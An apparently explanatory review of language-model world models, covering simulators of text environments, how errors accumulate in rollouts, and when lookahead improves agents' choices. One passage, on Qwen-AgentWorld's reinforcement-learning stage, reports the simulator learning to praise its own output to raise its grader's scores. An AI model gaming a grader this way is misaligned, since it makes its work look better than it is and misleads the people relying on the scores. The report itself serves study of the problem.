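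New rooms in ALFWorld follow the same rules as the training rooms, so they are a mild test of generalization. Lu and colleagues also trained agents only in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rate was 5.7%, about the same as before training, and the average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 23.1 to 13.2. With PaW, the success rate was 10.8% and the score was 44.8. Training on observations also helped the terminal agents on code-editing tasks in six programming languages. The 4B agent trained this way solved 13.9% of them in a single attempt, compared with 9.7% for the action-only agent. At 8B, the rates were 14.2% and 12.7%.

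An agent could in principle adapt to a new environment by learning only to predict observations, which would be useful where nobody can check whether it has succeeded. Shrivastava and colleagues trained their best 8B model for up to 100 more steps on new tasks using only the observation loss, discarding attempts that contained malformed commands. Success rose by 10.0 points on Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 points on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. These figures use the best result during each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. The researchers suspect that the results differ because of what the agent can observe. A Python error usually points to the line that caused it, whereas tasks in the third set often depend on files, settings and processes that the terminal doesn't display.

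## How faithfully can a language model simulate an environment?

In the last section's experiments, agents practised prediction only to get better at acting. A language world model can also be a separate system that takes the environment's place. For example, when the agent sends "push", the model might reply "The door stays shut". Such a simulator is useful when the real system is slow, costly or impossible to copy, or when actions in it can't be undone. Fine-tuned models can simulate simple household games almost perfectly. They are much less reliable for shops, search engines and company databases, where the right reply depends on facts or rules that the model has not seen.

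### Building a simulator

The simulator receives the history, the agent's latest action and usually a description of the environment. In a rollout, every observation in the history after the first is one of the simulator's own earlier predictions.

The simplest way to simulate an environment with a language model is to prompt an existing model with a description of the environment, the history and perhaps a few example transitions. Developers can also fine-tune a model on recorded runs, computing the loss only on the environment's replies. They can then add reinforcement learning, rewarding the model according to how well its predictions match the real observations. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, such a reward can ignore harmless differences in wording, but the model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the grading.

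### Five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in five environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple laboratory experiments), TextWorld (adventure games), WebShop (shopping tasks) and StableToolBench (single calls to online tools). GPT-4o produced the recorded runs, including failures, for the first four: 40,000 in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop. The StableToolBench data were 160,000 public pairs of calls and replies. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole observation matched exactly and the model correctly predicted whether the task was complete.

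| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, 50 examples | 64.5% | 62.3% | 42.1% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o stopped improving after 10 to 20 examples, so more examples would not have closed the gap. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Exact matching can also mark correct predictions wrong in TextWorld, which can describe the same state in several ways.

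To test whole rollouts, agents attempted tasks entirely inside the simulator, and their actions were then replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator.

| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
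|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the real environment | 61.5% | 45.4% | 99.5% | 30.2% |
| Success inside the simulator | 58.2% | 42.1% | 99.9% | 21.8% |
| Success of the replayed actions | 59.2% | 41.1% | 91.6% | 20.1% |
| Consistency ratio | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A replay can succeed despite some wrong observations, so a high ratio doesn't mean that every prediction was right. The ratio also depends on the agent. In WebShop it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, whose weaker play led to situations that were rare in GPT-4o's runs. More varied data helped. When the researchers replaced 4,000 runs by GPT-4o in SciWorld with 1,000 runs from each of four agents, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

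### Why a kitchen is easier than a shop

In ALFWorld, the simulator receives a list, hidden from the agent, of what every closed cabinet and drawer contains. When the agent opens cabinet 3, the simulator only has to look up its contents. The remaining rules are few and fixed. The fine-tuned models also worked well with new layouts and new types of room, with average ratios of at least 0.94.

A product search in WebShop depends on a huge catalogue and a ranking method. The simulator has neither, so it can write a plausible page of results but can't work out the right one. Similarly, when a call in StableToolBench requested the bank codes for Japan, the real tool returned entries such as AEON Bank. The simulator returned the same kind of reply, but with an invented "Nippon Bank" and the code 09876543.

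The effect of extra data fits this explanation. In the three games, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as a 7-billion-parameter one. In WebShop, accuracy took up to 70,000 runs to level off, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. Larger models helped in both. The clearest evidence is that GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when Li, Wang and colleagues supplied the missing facts by starting WebShop rollouts with real search results.

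### How errors accumulate

If each prediction is right with probability p and errors are independent, a rollout of n steps has no errors with probability pⁿ. About 61% of 50-step rollouts have no errors when accuracy is 99% per step, but only about 8% when it is 95%. For 90% of 50-step rollouts to have no errors, a simulator would need 99.8% accuracy per step.

This arithmetic can understate how reliable a simulator is. At 70.6% accuracy, only 3% of ten-step rollouts in TextWorld would match the real game exactly, yet the consistency ratio was 0.92. Some mismatches are probably only differences in wording, and others don't affect the task. Errors can also cluster in a few rollouts. A simulator that is perfect in nine rollouts out of ten and right on half the steps in the tenth has an average accuracy of 95%, but about 90% of its rollouts are free of error.

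One-step tests can also overestimate the simulator's accuracy, because they always supply the real history. In a longer simulation, each prediction becomes part of the history for the next. If the simulator wrongly reports that the lever is stuck, it will probably also keep the door shut when the agent pushes.

One wrong rule can invalidate almost every rollout. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to simulate ALFWorld. An agent solved 97% of the tasks inside the simulation, but only 3% of its action sequences worked in the real game. When the agent acted directly in the real game, it solved 93%. In one example, the agent used the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object had been moved, and all its later replies were consistent with that. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object somewhere,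 so this error alone could account for much of the gap.

Real observations can stop an error from spreading. Suppose that one error spoils every later prediction until a real observation restores the correct state. The expected share of good predictions in a stretch of n steps is then

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

| Accuracy per step | 50-step rollouts free of error | Good predictions, no real observations | Good predictions, state restored every ten steps |
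|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 8% | 35% | 76% |

A real observation only helps if it reveals what the simulator got wrong. Seeing a closed door, for example, doesn't show whether the latch is free. The developer must also be able to get the observation without carrying out the imagined actions. Searching for a product is safe because, unlike buying it, it changes nothing in the shop.

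### One simulator for seven domains

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described a much broader simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. It covers tool servers, web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers, and represents screens as text. The team used more than 10 million recorded runs and trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict observations from recorded runs, and also reads specialist texts on subjects such as medicine and law. The loss mostly skips replies that just repeat the agent's input.
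2. It learns to reason in writing before it predicts, from 7,094 selected examples.
3. It practises by reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. Most of the reward comes from a language model that grades each prediction, and the rest from programs that check whether a prediction is correct.

In the third stage, the model began adding praise for its own output to its predictions, which raised its grades. To counter this, the team used the program checks and had the grader require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable.

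AgentWorldBench tests simulators on 2,170 steps from real runs on nine agent benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism, and completeness and concision. File contents and calculations have to match exactly, but a process number only has to be plausible. The score is the average rating rescaled to 0–100, so it measures how close the predictions are to the real observations rather than the share that are correct.

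| Simulator | Tool servers | Search | Command line | Software engineering | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (no simulator training) | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 64.8 | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
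| Qwen3.5, 35B (no simulator training) | 57.9 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

Qwen-AgentWorld's lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, but the training clearly helped, especially the smaller model. Search was the hardest domain for every model, as the WebShop results would suggest. When the team applied reinforcement learning only to command-line predictions, scores also rose by 5 to 12 points in the other three domains tested. Most of what the model learned was therefore not specific to the command line, though some of it may have been how to satisfy the grader.

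Language models do less well on a stricter test. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predicted replies to 1,632 actions with the replies obtained by executing them, and fails any prediction with a wrong value. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the items, Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.5%. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and safety refusals lowered the scores of four Claude models.

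The models passed 43.5% of items on average when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it also changed things it didn't name. For example, deleting a library member should also remove that member's loans. Almost all of the harder items also depend on events from the start of a long history, so it's unclear whether the models failed to trace the action's effects or lost track of earlier events.

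### Training agents on simulated experience

Even an imperfect simulator can be useful for training agents. Li, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to imitate successful runs in SciWorld. Training on 1,000 runs from a simulator worked about as well as training on 1,000 from the real game, and combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. They also raised GPT-4o's success rate in WebShop from 29.4% to as much as 34.9% by checking purchases in a simulator before making them.

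The Qwen team trained agents by reinforcement learning inside Qwen-AgentWorld and then tested them in real environments. One experiment used about 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, an agent platform the simulator had not been trained on. The agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, was the simulator instead, the agent scored only 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's quality mattered.

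In an experiment with tool servers, ordinary simulation didn't reliably help the agent. Its score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator had detailed instructions for each task, including which errors to introduce, which results to withhold, and what final state counted as success. The gain may therefore come from harder practice, better information about the environment, or both.

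For web search, the team avoided the problem of unknown facts by having the simulator act as a search engine in fictional worlds, such as one with a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. An agent trained there improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, while one trained for the same time with a live search engine reached 45.6. A simulator used to train this skill must reproduce the search process accurately, but it can invent the facts.

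The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of its search results. The agent trained on it came to open more pages per task (4.0, up from 2.5), while the agent trained on live search opened fewer (1.5). Leaving out full answers could explain the advantage of the agent trained on the simulator, and training on a live search engine with shortened results might also lead an agent to open more pages.

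### Simulators that use tools and keep hidden state

A simulator that only reads the conversation so far has to reconstruct the hidden state every time it replies. Trace2Env (Long et al., October 2026) stores the state explicitly. It turns recorded runs into a "worldbook" of possible actions, state variables, apparent rules and the original transitions. During a simulation, a language model looks up relevant entries and proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary software checks the changes before saving them. If the agent deletes a file, the command may print nothing, but the saved state records the deletion, so a later attempt to read the file will fail.

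With GPT-5.6 Sol, Trace2Env raised the average score for one-step predictions in seven environments from 69.5 to 75.9, on the same scale as AgentWorldBench. Most of this gain came from the worldbook, since adding it to the prompt was enough to raise the score to 74.4. The effect on rollouts was much larger. In ALFWorld, where the worldbook came from just 40 successful runs, the share of action sequences that worked in the real game rose from 3% to 85%. In SciWorld, it rose from 45% to 60%. The agent solved fewer tasks in this simulation than in one produced by plain prompting, because the simulator accepted fewer impossible actions.

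Trace2Env is meant for systems that are no longer available. For systems that are still running, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator read-only access to the real system. The simulator can look up records in several steps and run Python to construct the reply, so it doesn't have to copy a long document word by word.

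When each record points to the next, a simulator needs far fewer reads if it can look records up one at a time than if it must choose them all in advance. Suppose a customer's record identifies an account, the account identifies a policy, and the policy identifies an exception that determines the reply, with ten possibilities at each stage. Reading one record at a time takes at most four reads. A simulator that must choose its reads in advance has 1,000 possible paths to cover. If the answer is ten bits long, the researchers' bound shows that it needs at least 800 reads to keep its error rate below 10%.

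In tests of the simulator, agents chose between several simulated runs. Averaged over all settings, their success rate was 40 percentage points higher than with a prompted simulator. In the settings that also included a trained simulator, it was 12 points higher than with that one. Even when agents had only one simulated run per task and so could not choose, success on one set of customer service tasks rose from 9.7% to 66.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the simulator. But the live system only shows the state before the simulated actions. After a simulated deletion, for example, the record still exists in the live system, so the simulator has to keep track of the deletion.

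### When the rules change

Business software is difficult to simulate because each customer can set its own rules. Marking a problem as urgent at one company might assign it to someone, start a timer and create another record, while at another company it might do none of this. Administrators also keep changing the rules. But the rules are usually stored in the system, where an agent with the right permissions can read them.

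In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (ICML 2026), Nair, Bechard and colleagues compared learning such rules in advance with reading them when needed. They collected 27,243 transitions from 64 simulated companies on ServiceNow, a business software platform that executed the actual rules, and fine-tuned three open models to predict which database fields an action would change. They then tested the models on CascadeBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tables in which each action triggers three to seven rules.

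The score is the number of changes the model predicted correctly divided by the number of distinct changes that it predicted or that happened. If an action changes four fields and the model predicts four changes, two of them correctly, the score is 2/6, or 33%.

The fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B scored 91.6% and the fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B scored 82.0% on data like that used in training. On CascadeBench, they scored only 41.3% and 40.5%, even with the relevant rules in the prompt. Part of this drop may reflect harder questions, but the same models scored 38.0% and 39.0% there without fine-tuning, so most of the benefit of training had disappeared. Qwen3.5-27B kept more of the benefit, scoring 50.9% with fine-tuning and 40.4% without.

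The researchers also built a "discovery agent", which starts without the rules but can query the live system up to 15 times before it predicts. The table shows scores on CascadeBench.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Looks up the rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 32.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.5% | 32.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 40.5% | 28.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 50.9% | 21.5% | 10.6% |
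| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 41.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Without the rules, the fine-tuned models did about as badly as the general ones. Looking up the rules roughly tripled the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the fine-tuned Qwen3.6, but barely helped Gemma, probably because it used the query tool unreliably.

Reading the system through queries also made errors accumulate more slowly. In a separate test on ServiceNow, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the results of five successive actions, building on its own earlier predictions. Without queries, its score fell from 39.5% on the first action to 10.5% on the fifth. With queries, it fell from 44.8% to 19.9%.

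In the ICML abstract, the researchers call discovery at run time "a more robust foundation" than training in advance. In the full paper, they argue only that it complements training, a claim that fits the results better. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) also reports that retrieving relevant material for each prediction beat fine-tuning in an environment called Chameleon.

Discovery works only if the agent has permission to read the rules, and some results depend on the order in which the software runs them. Models also struggle to follow rules they can read. In two examples that Nair and colleagues examined in detail, the models correctly predicted 75% to 85% of the changes caused by the first two rules, but only 4% to 11% of those caused by rules that ran late in the sequence.

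## When does looking ahead improve an agent's choices?

Even with a perfect simulator, an agent still has to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it, and it can go wrong at each step. In a November 2026 experiment, language-model agents chose much better when they could read the true result of each option beforehand, but their own predictions made almost no difference to single choices. In an earlier test, most agents did slightly worse when they could consult an exact copy of their environment.

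### From prediction to action

The simplest way for an agent to use a prediction is to check one action before taking it. For example, it might consider "push", predict that the door will stay shut, and propose a different action. An agent can also predict the results of several candidate actions and take the one that looks best. To look further ahead, it can search a tree of rollouts, predicting the results of the next possible actions from each predicted result. Li and colleagues note that the number of futures explored grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

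A prediction is also useful after the agent acts. If the real observation differs from it, the agent knows that the rest of its plan may be based on a mistake. Chu and colleagues add that if predictions keep failing whatever the agent plans, a new plan isn't enough and the agent has to revise the model itself.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, study the comparison of candidates. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

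```
def choose(goal, history, candidates):
    best, best_score = None, 0
    for action in candidates:
        predicted = simulate(history, action)
        score = rate(goal, history, action, predicted)  # 1 to 9
        if score > best_score:
            best, best_score = action, score
    return best
```

The same language model can both simulate and rate. Suppose an agent is at the latched door and hasn't pulled the lever. The table gives invented ratings for when the simulator is accurate and when it is inaccurate.

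| Candidate | Accurate prediction | Rating | Inaccurate prediction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | The door stays shut. | 2 | The door opens. | 9 |
| walk | You see a lever. | 6 | You see a lever. | 6 |
| wait | Nothing changes. | 1 | Nothing changes. | 1 |

The inaccurate simulator correctly predicts the outcomes of two of the three actions, but its one error makes the agent push instead of walk. If nothing corrects the simulator when the push fails, the agent may keep pushing.

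Chen and Chen found a case in the household game ALFWorld where an incorrect simulation made a model rate a useless move above the right one. Llama-3.1-8B had to examine a CD under a lamp and was standing at the bin that held the CD. Without simulation, it rated picking up the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, where it already was, at 6.82. It then simulated going to the bin and predicted that it would arrive and see the CD, which raised that move's rating to 7.47. The game would actually have returned "Nothing happens", and when the model was given that result, it rated the move at only 5.04.

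### RAP and WebDreamer

RAP (Hao et al., 2023) was an early system that used a language model to search a tree of possible actions. The model both proposes the actions and predicts their results. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly extends a promising branch and uses the outcome to update its estimates of how good the actions that led there are.

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RAP with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent reasons in text before acting but doesn't search. With each of three small models, RAP did better than ReAct in ALFWorld and worse in WebShop. With Qwen3-8B, for example, RAP solved 28.6% of ALFWorld tasks and ReAct 19.3%, while in WebShop RAP solved 12.4% and ReAct 18.6%. This fits the finding that language models can simulate a kitchen more easily than a shop whose catalogue they haven't seen.

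WebDreamer (2024) compares possible actions instead of searching a tree. A language model predicts how each action would change a web page, then rates the predictions. Chen and Chen cite a rise in GPT-4o's success rate from 26.0% to 37.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. But they point out that the supporting tests removed the whole simulation, including the text describing each action. The gain could therefore have come from the extra description rather than from accurate predictions.

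### What a simulation adds

To separate these explanations, Chen and Chen kept the rating procedure fixed and changed only the note attached to each action. They used 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions, one of which was impossible in the current state. A planning program with full information identified the best action for each decision, and the table shows how often each model chose it.

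| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Swapping the predictions in the notes lowered the models' accuracy and supplying true results raised it, so the models did use the notes. A model's own predictions made no difference because they either contained the same mistakes as its choices or repeated information it already had. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but most of the failures they caught were for actions they already rated lowest. Predictions from another model did help Llama, whose accuracy was 5.0 points higher with Qwen's predictions than with no notes.

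The results differed over whole games, where agents proposed their own candidates and had to use a growing history. In 134 new games, Qwen succeeded 81.3% of the time when it rated candidates without notes and 90.3% of the time with its own predictions. It did no better with true results, succeeding 88.8% of the time. Yet when Qwen followed a prediction that the target object was in an unvisited place, the object was there only 32% of the time.

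Much of this benefit seems to come from reminding the agent of what it has seen. A note that only repeated the agent's last observation of each destination, with no prediction, raised success to 87.3%. Without notes, agents often searched the same shelves twice.

The whole procedure did not improve Gemma's success rate. The model succeeded in 77.6% of games when it simply acted, 70.9% when it rated candidates without notes, and 76.9% when it also simulated them. Each condition had only one sampling run, so small differences could be luck.

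### How far ahead to look

A longer rollout can reveal later consequences, but its predictions become less reliable. Imagine-then-Plan therefore lets the agent choose how many steps to simulate at each decision, including none. The agent and simulator take turns producing the rollout, which the agent reflects on before choosing a real action. Liu and colleagues built one version that relies on prompting and another that learns how many steps to simulate.

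The trained version starts from expert demonstrations, which show the right actions but not how much lookahead they need. For each demonstrated action a*, the researchers pick the number of steps k that maximises

log p(a* | s, rollout of k steps) − λk,

where s is the current state and λ is a penalty on lookahead. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.40 without lookahead, 0.70 after one step and 0.75 after two. The scores are −0.92, −0.56 and −0.69, so the label is one step. Reinforcement learning then refines both the actions and the choice of k. It deducts 0.2 from the reward for each imagined step and only 0.01 for each real one, so it discourages the agent from imagining more than it needs.

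In ALFWorld, the trained version solved 88.6% of tasks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 70.7% after imitation alone. The prompted version solved 41.4%, compared with 19.3% for ReAct. Much of each gain came from using more computation. Choosing among several candidates without a world model, using a similar amount of computation, solved 78.1% with training and 36.4% without. The prompted version's remaining gain is about seven of the 140 test tasks.

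When the agent looked ahead a fixed number of steps, its success in ALFWorld peaked at three steps and then fell. Letting the agent choose how far to look ahead worked better and used less computation. Even so, the trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision, and it spent more than half of that time imagining future steps.

In a later test reported in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompted version did much worse, lowering success in seven of eight combinations of model, agent type and environment. The largest fall, for GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, was from 50.0% to 30.6%. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had trained their simulator on the environment, while the retest used the agent's own model without such training. In a separate test, one of the two models used this way predicted the exact next observation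 in less than 2% of steps.

Zhang and colleagues built WorldEvolver, a more cautious system. It predicts the result of one drafted action and hides the prediction from the agent if the simulator's average confidence in its words is too low. After the real action, it stores the result and turns failed predictions into written rules for later use. With Gemma 4 26B, success over five attempts rose in all four settings, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. With GPT-5.4-mini, it rose in two settings and fell in two, and none of the differences was clear.

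Better predictions also didn't reliably lead to better choices. Erasing WorldEvolver's memory before each new run in ScienceWorld reduced exact predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar test of planning without the confidence filter, success fell by only 1.1 points. The planning test kept memory across five attempts at the same task, which probably reduced the effect. An agent can also recover from many errors once it sees the real result.

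### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that read images and text. The models could try actions in an exact copy of the environment without affecting the real one, which removed the problem of inaccurate predictions. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The table shows averages over them.

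| Model | Attempts that used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

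Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every attempt, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 used it selectively, and its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. Some of that rise may be luck, because the reported rates imply only 64 attempts at the task.

The researchers also tested models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called the generator, six other models called it in under 10% of cases, and accuracy hardly changed. Vague requests produced ambiguous scenes, which then confused the model that made the requests.

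In the action tasks, the most common problems included repeating the same actions and replanning without making progress. Agents also misread predictions and lost track of the task. They often simulated only the action they already favoured and treated the result as confirmation. Some overrode a correct prediction with their own reasoning. GPT-4o helped sort these failures into categories, so the exact share of each is uncertain.

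When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks, and it fell by more than when simulation was optional. Attempts with more simulator calls also succeeded less often, although difficult tasks may prompt more calls. Part of the harm may come from the turn limit. In the published algorithm, each simulated action uses up a turn, just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates every move could run out of turns.

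These models date from 2024 and 2025. Later agents are better at using simulators, though the Claude models in Tycho's November tests still rarely chose to build one.

### Learning when to plan

Agents that plan without a simulator can also plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write a plan in text and follow it for several steps. They argue that a new plan is worthwhile only if the expected gain in reward outweighs the extra text, the delay, and the instability caused by constantly changing plans.

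Llama-3.3-70B was prompted to plan at different fixed intervals in Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. In both, it did better when it planned at an intermediate frequency than when it planned at every step or never. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most.

Telling the agent to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 Crafter runs that included plans at varied intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for planning text. The resulting agent scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and wrote 85% less text. Without training on the example plans first, an agent that could plan did worse after reinforcement learning than one that couldn't.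 Qian and colleagues also suggest training agents to decide when to simulate, but they did not test this.

### When is simulation worth its cost?

Looking ahead can correct a wrong choice or spoil a right one. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly with probability e, and simulation corrects a share c of its wrong choices and spoils a share f of its right ones. If each wrong choice costs L and simulating costs k per decision, the expected gain is

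L × [e × c − (1 − e) × f] − k.

Looking ahead improves an agent's choices when it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. An agent that errs in 15% of 1,000 decisions makes 150 mistakes. If simulation corrects 40% of them but turns 5% of the right choices into wrong ones, it removes 60 mistakes and adds about 43. If it turns 8% of the right choices into wrong ones, it adds 68 mistakes, more than it removes. For an agent that errs 32% of the time, the simulator with the 5% rate would remove 128 mistakes and add only 34. Better agents therefore need better simulators, which may be why WorldEvolver helped Gemma more reliably than GPT-5.4-mini.

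Several experiments suggest that looking ahead helps only if the simulator is accurate where errors would affect the agent's choices. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested a planner in a grid world with 48 kinds of faulty model. The planner's success rate differed by 60 percentage points between two models with almost the same total error. Rounding to the nearest cell removed small position errors, so they did no harm, but larger ones sent the planner to the wrong cells.

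A few steps can also matter more than all the others. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 31 environments. They used each model's predictions to check existing plans, propose actions and make plans, without a separate agent. Success depended mostly on key steps, and task length was a weak guide to difficulty. For example, a simulator that is right on 99.9% of routine steps would get through 40 of them without error 96% of the time. It would get through a 20-step task without error only 49% of the time if one of the steps was a key step that it gets right half the time. They also found that combining the three uses tended to make performance less stable.

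Developers can train for this kind of accuracy directly. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (Li, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tell apart the results of different actions on the same page, rather than to reproduce each page in full. This improved the ranking of actions and success on a web benchmark.

The benefit of looking ahead may depend most on information the agent can't have, such as what others are about to do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested lookahead in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. A simulator ranked up to ten candidate sets of orders by how much territory it predicted each would win. With access to the other players' orders, its choices were nearly as good as those made with the game's exact rules, but without them the agent gained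 almost nothing from lookahead. Considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the actual one.

This is expected when an agent picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With two options, the average excess is about 0.6 points. The simulations of GPT-6 Sol, a stronger general model, also made plans look more successful than they proved to be in the real game.

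The evidence that simulation helps when actions have serious or irreversible consequences is less direct, because none of these experiments varied the consequences while keeping everything else the same. The argument is that L is large for a command that deletes a customer's records, so preventing even a few mistakes justifies many predictions. Tycho's results fit this argument, since building and using a program saved real moves but required extra computation. Results from Sokoban, where a bad push can be permanent, are mixed. With the exact simulator available, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 14%, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 3% to zero.

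If an action takes little effort and is reversible, trying it is often better than simulating it. Sun and colleagues make a similar argument for tools such as web search. In Chen and Chen's experiment, true results helped most when the best move was to visit or open somewhere new, where they raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. The models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most three points in those cases. A model can't deduce what is in a closed cabinet, but an agent can find out in one step by opening it.

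Sometimes an action is dangerous but it is easy to check first. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a car changing lanes. A simulator might generate only futures in which the blind spot is empty, so the change looks safe. The driver needs to know how likely it is that a car is there now, and a glance over the shoulder gives better evidence of that than another simulated future.
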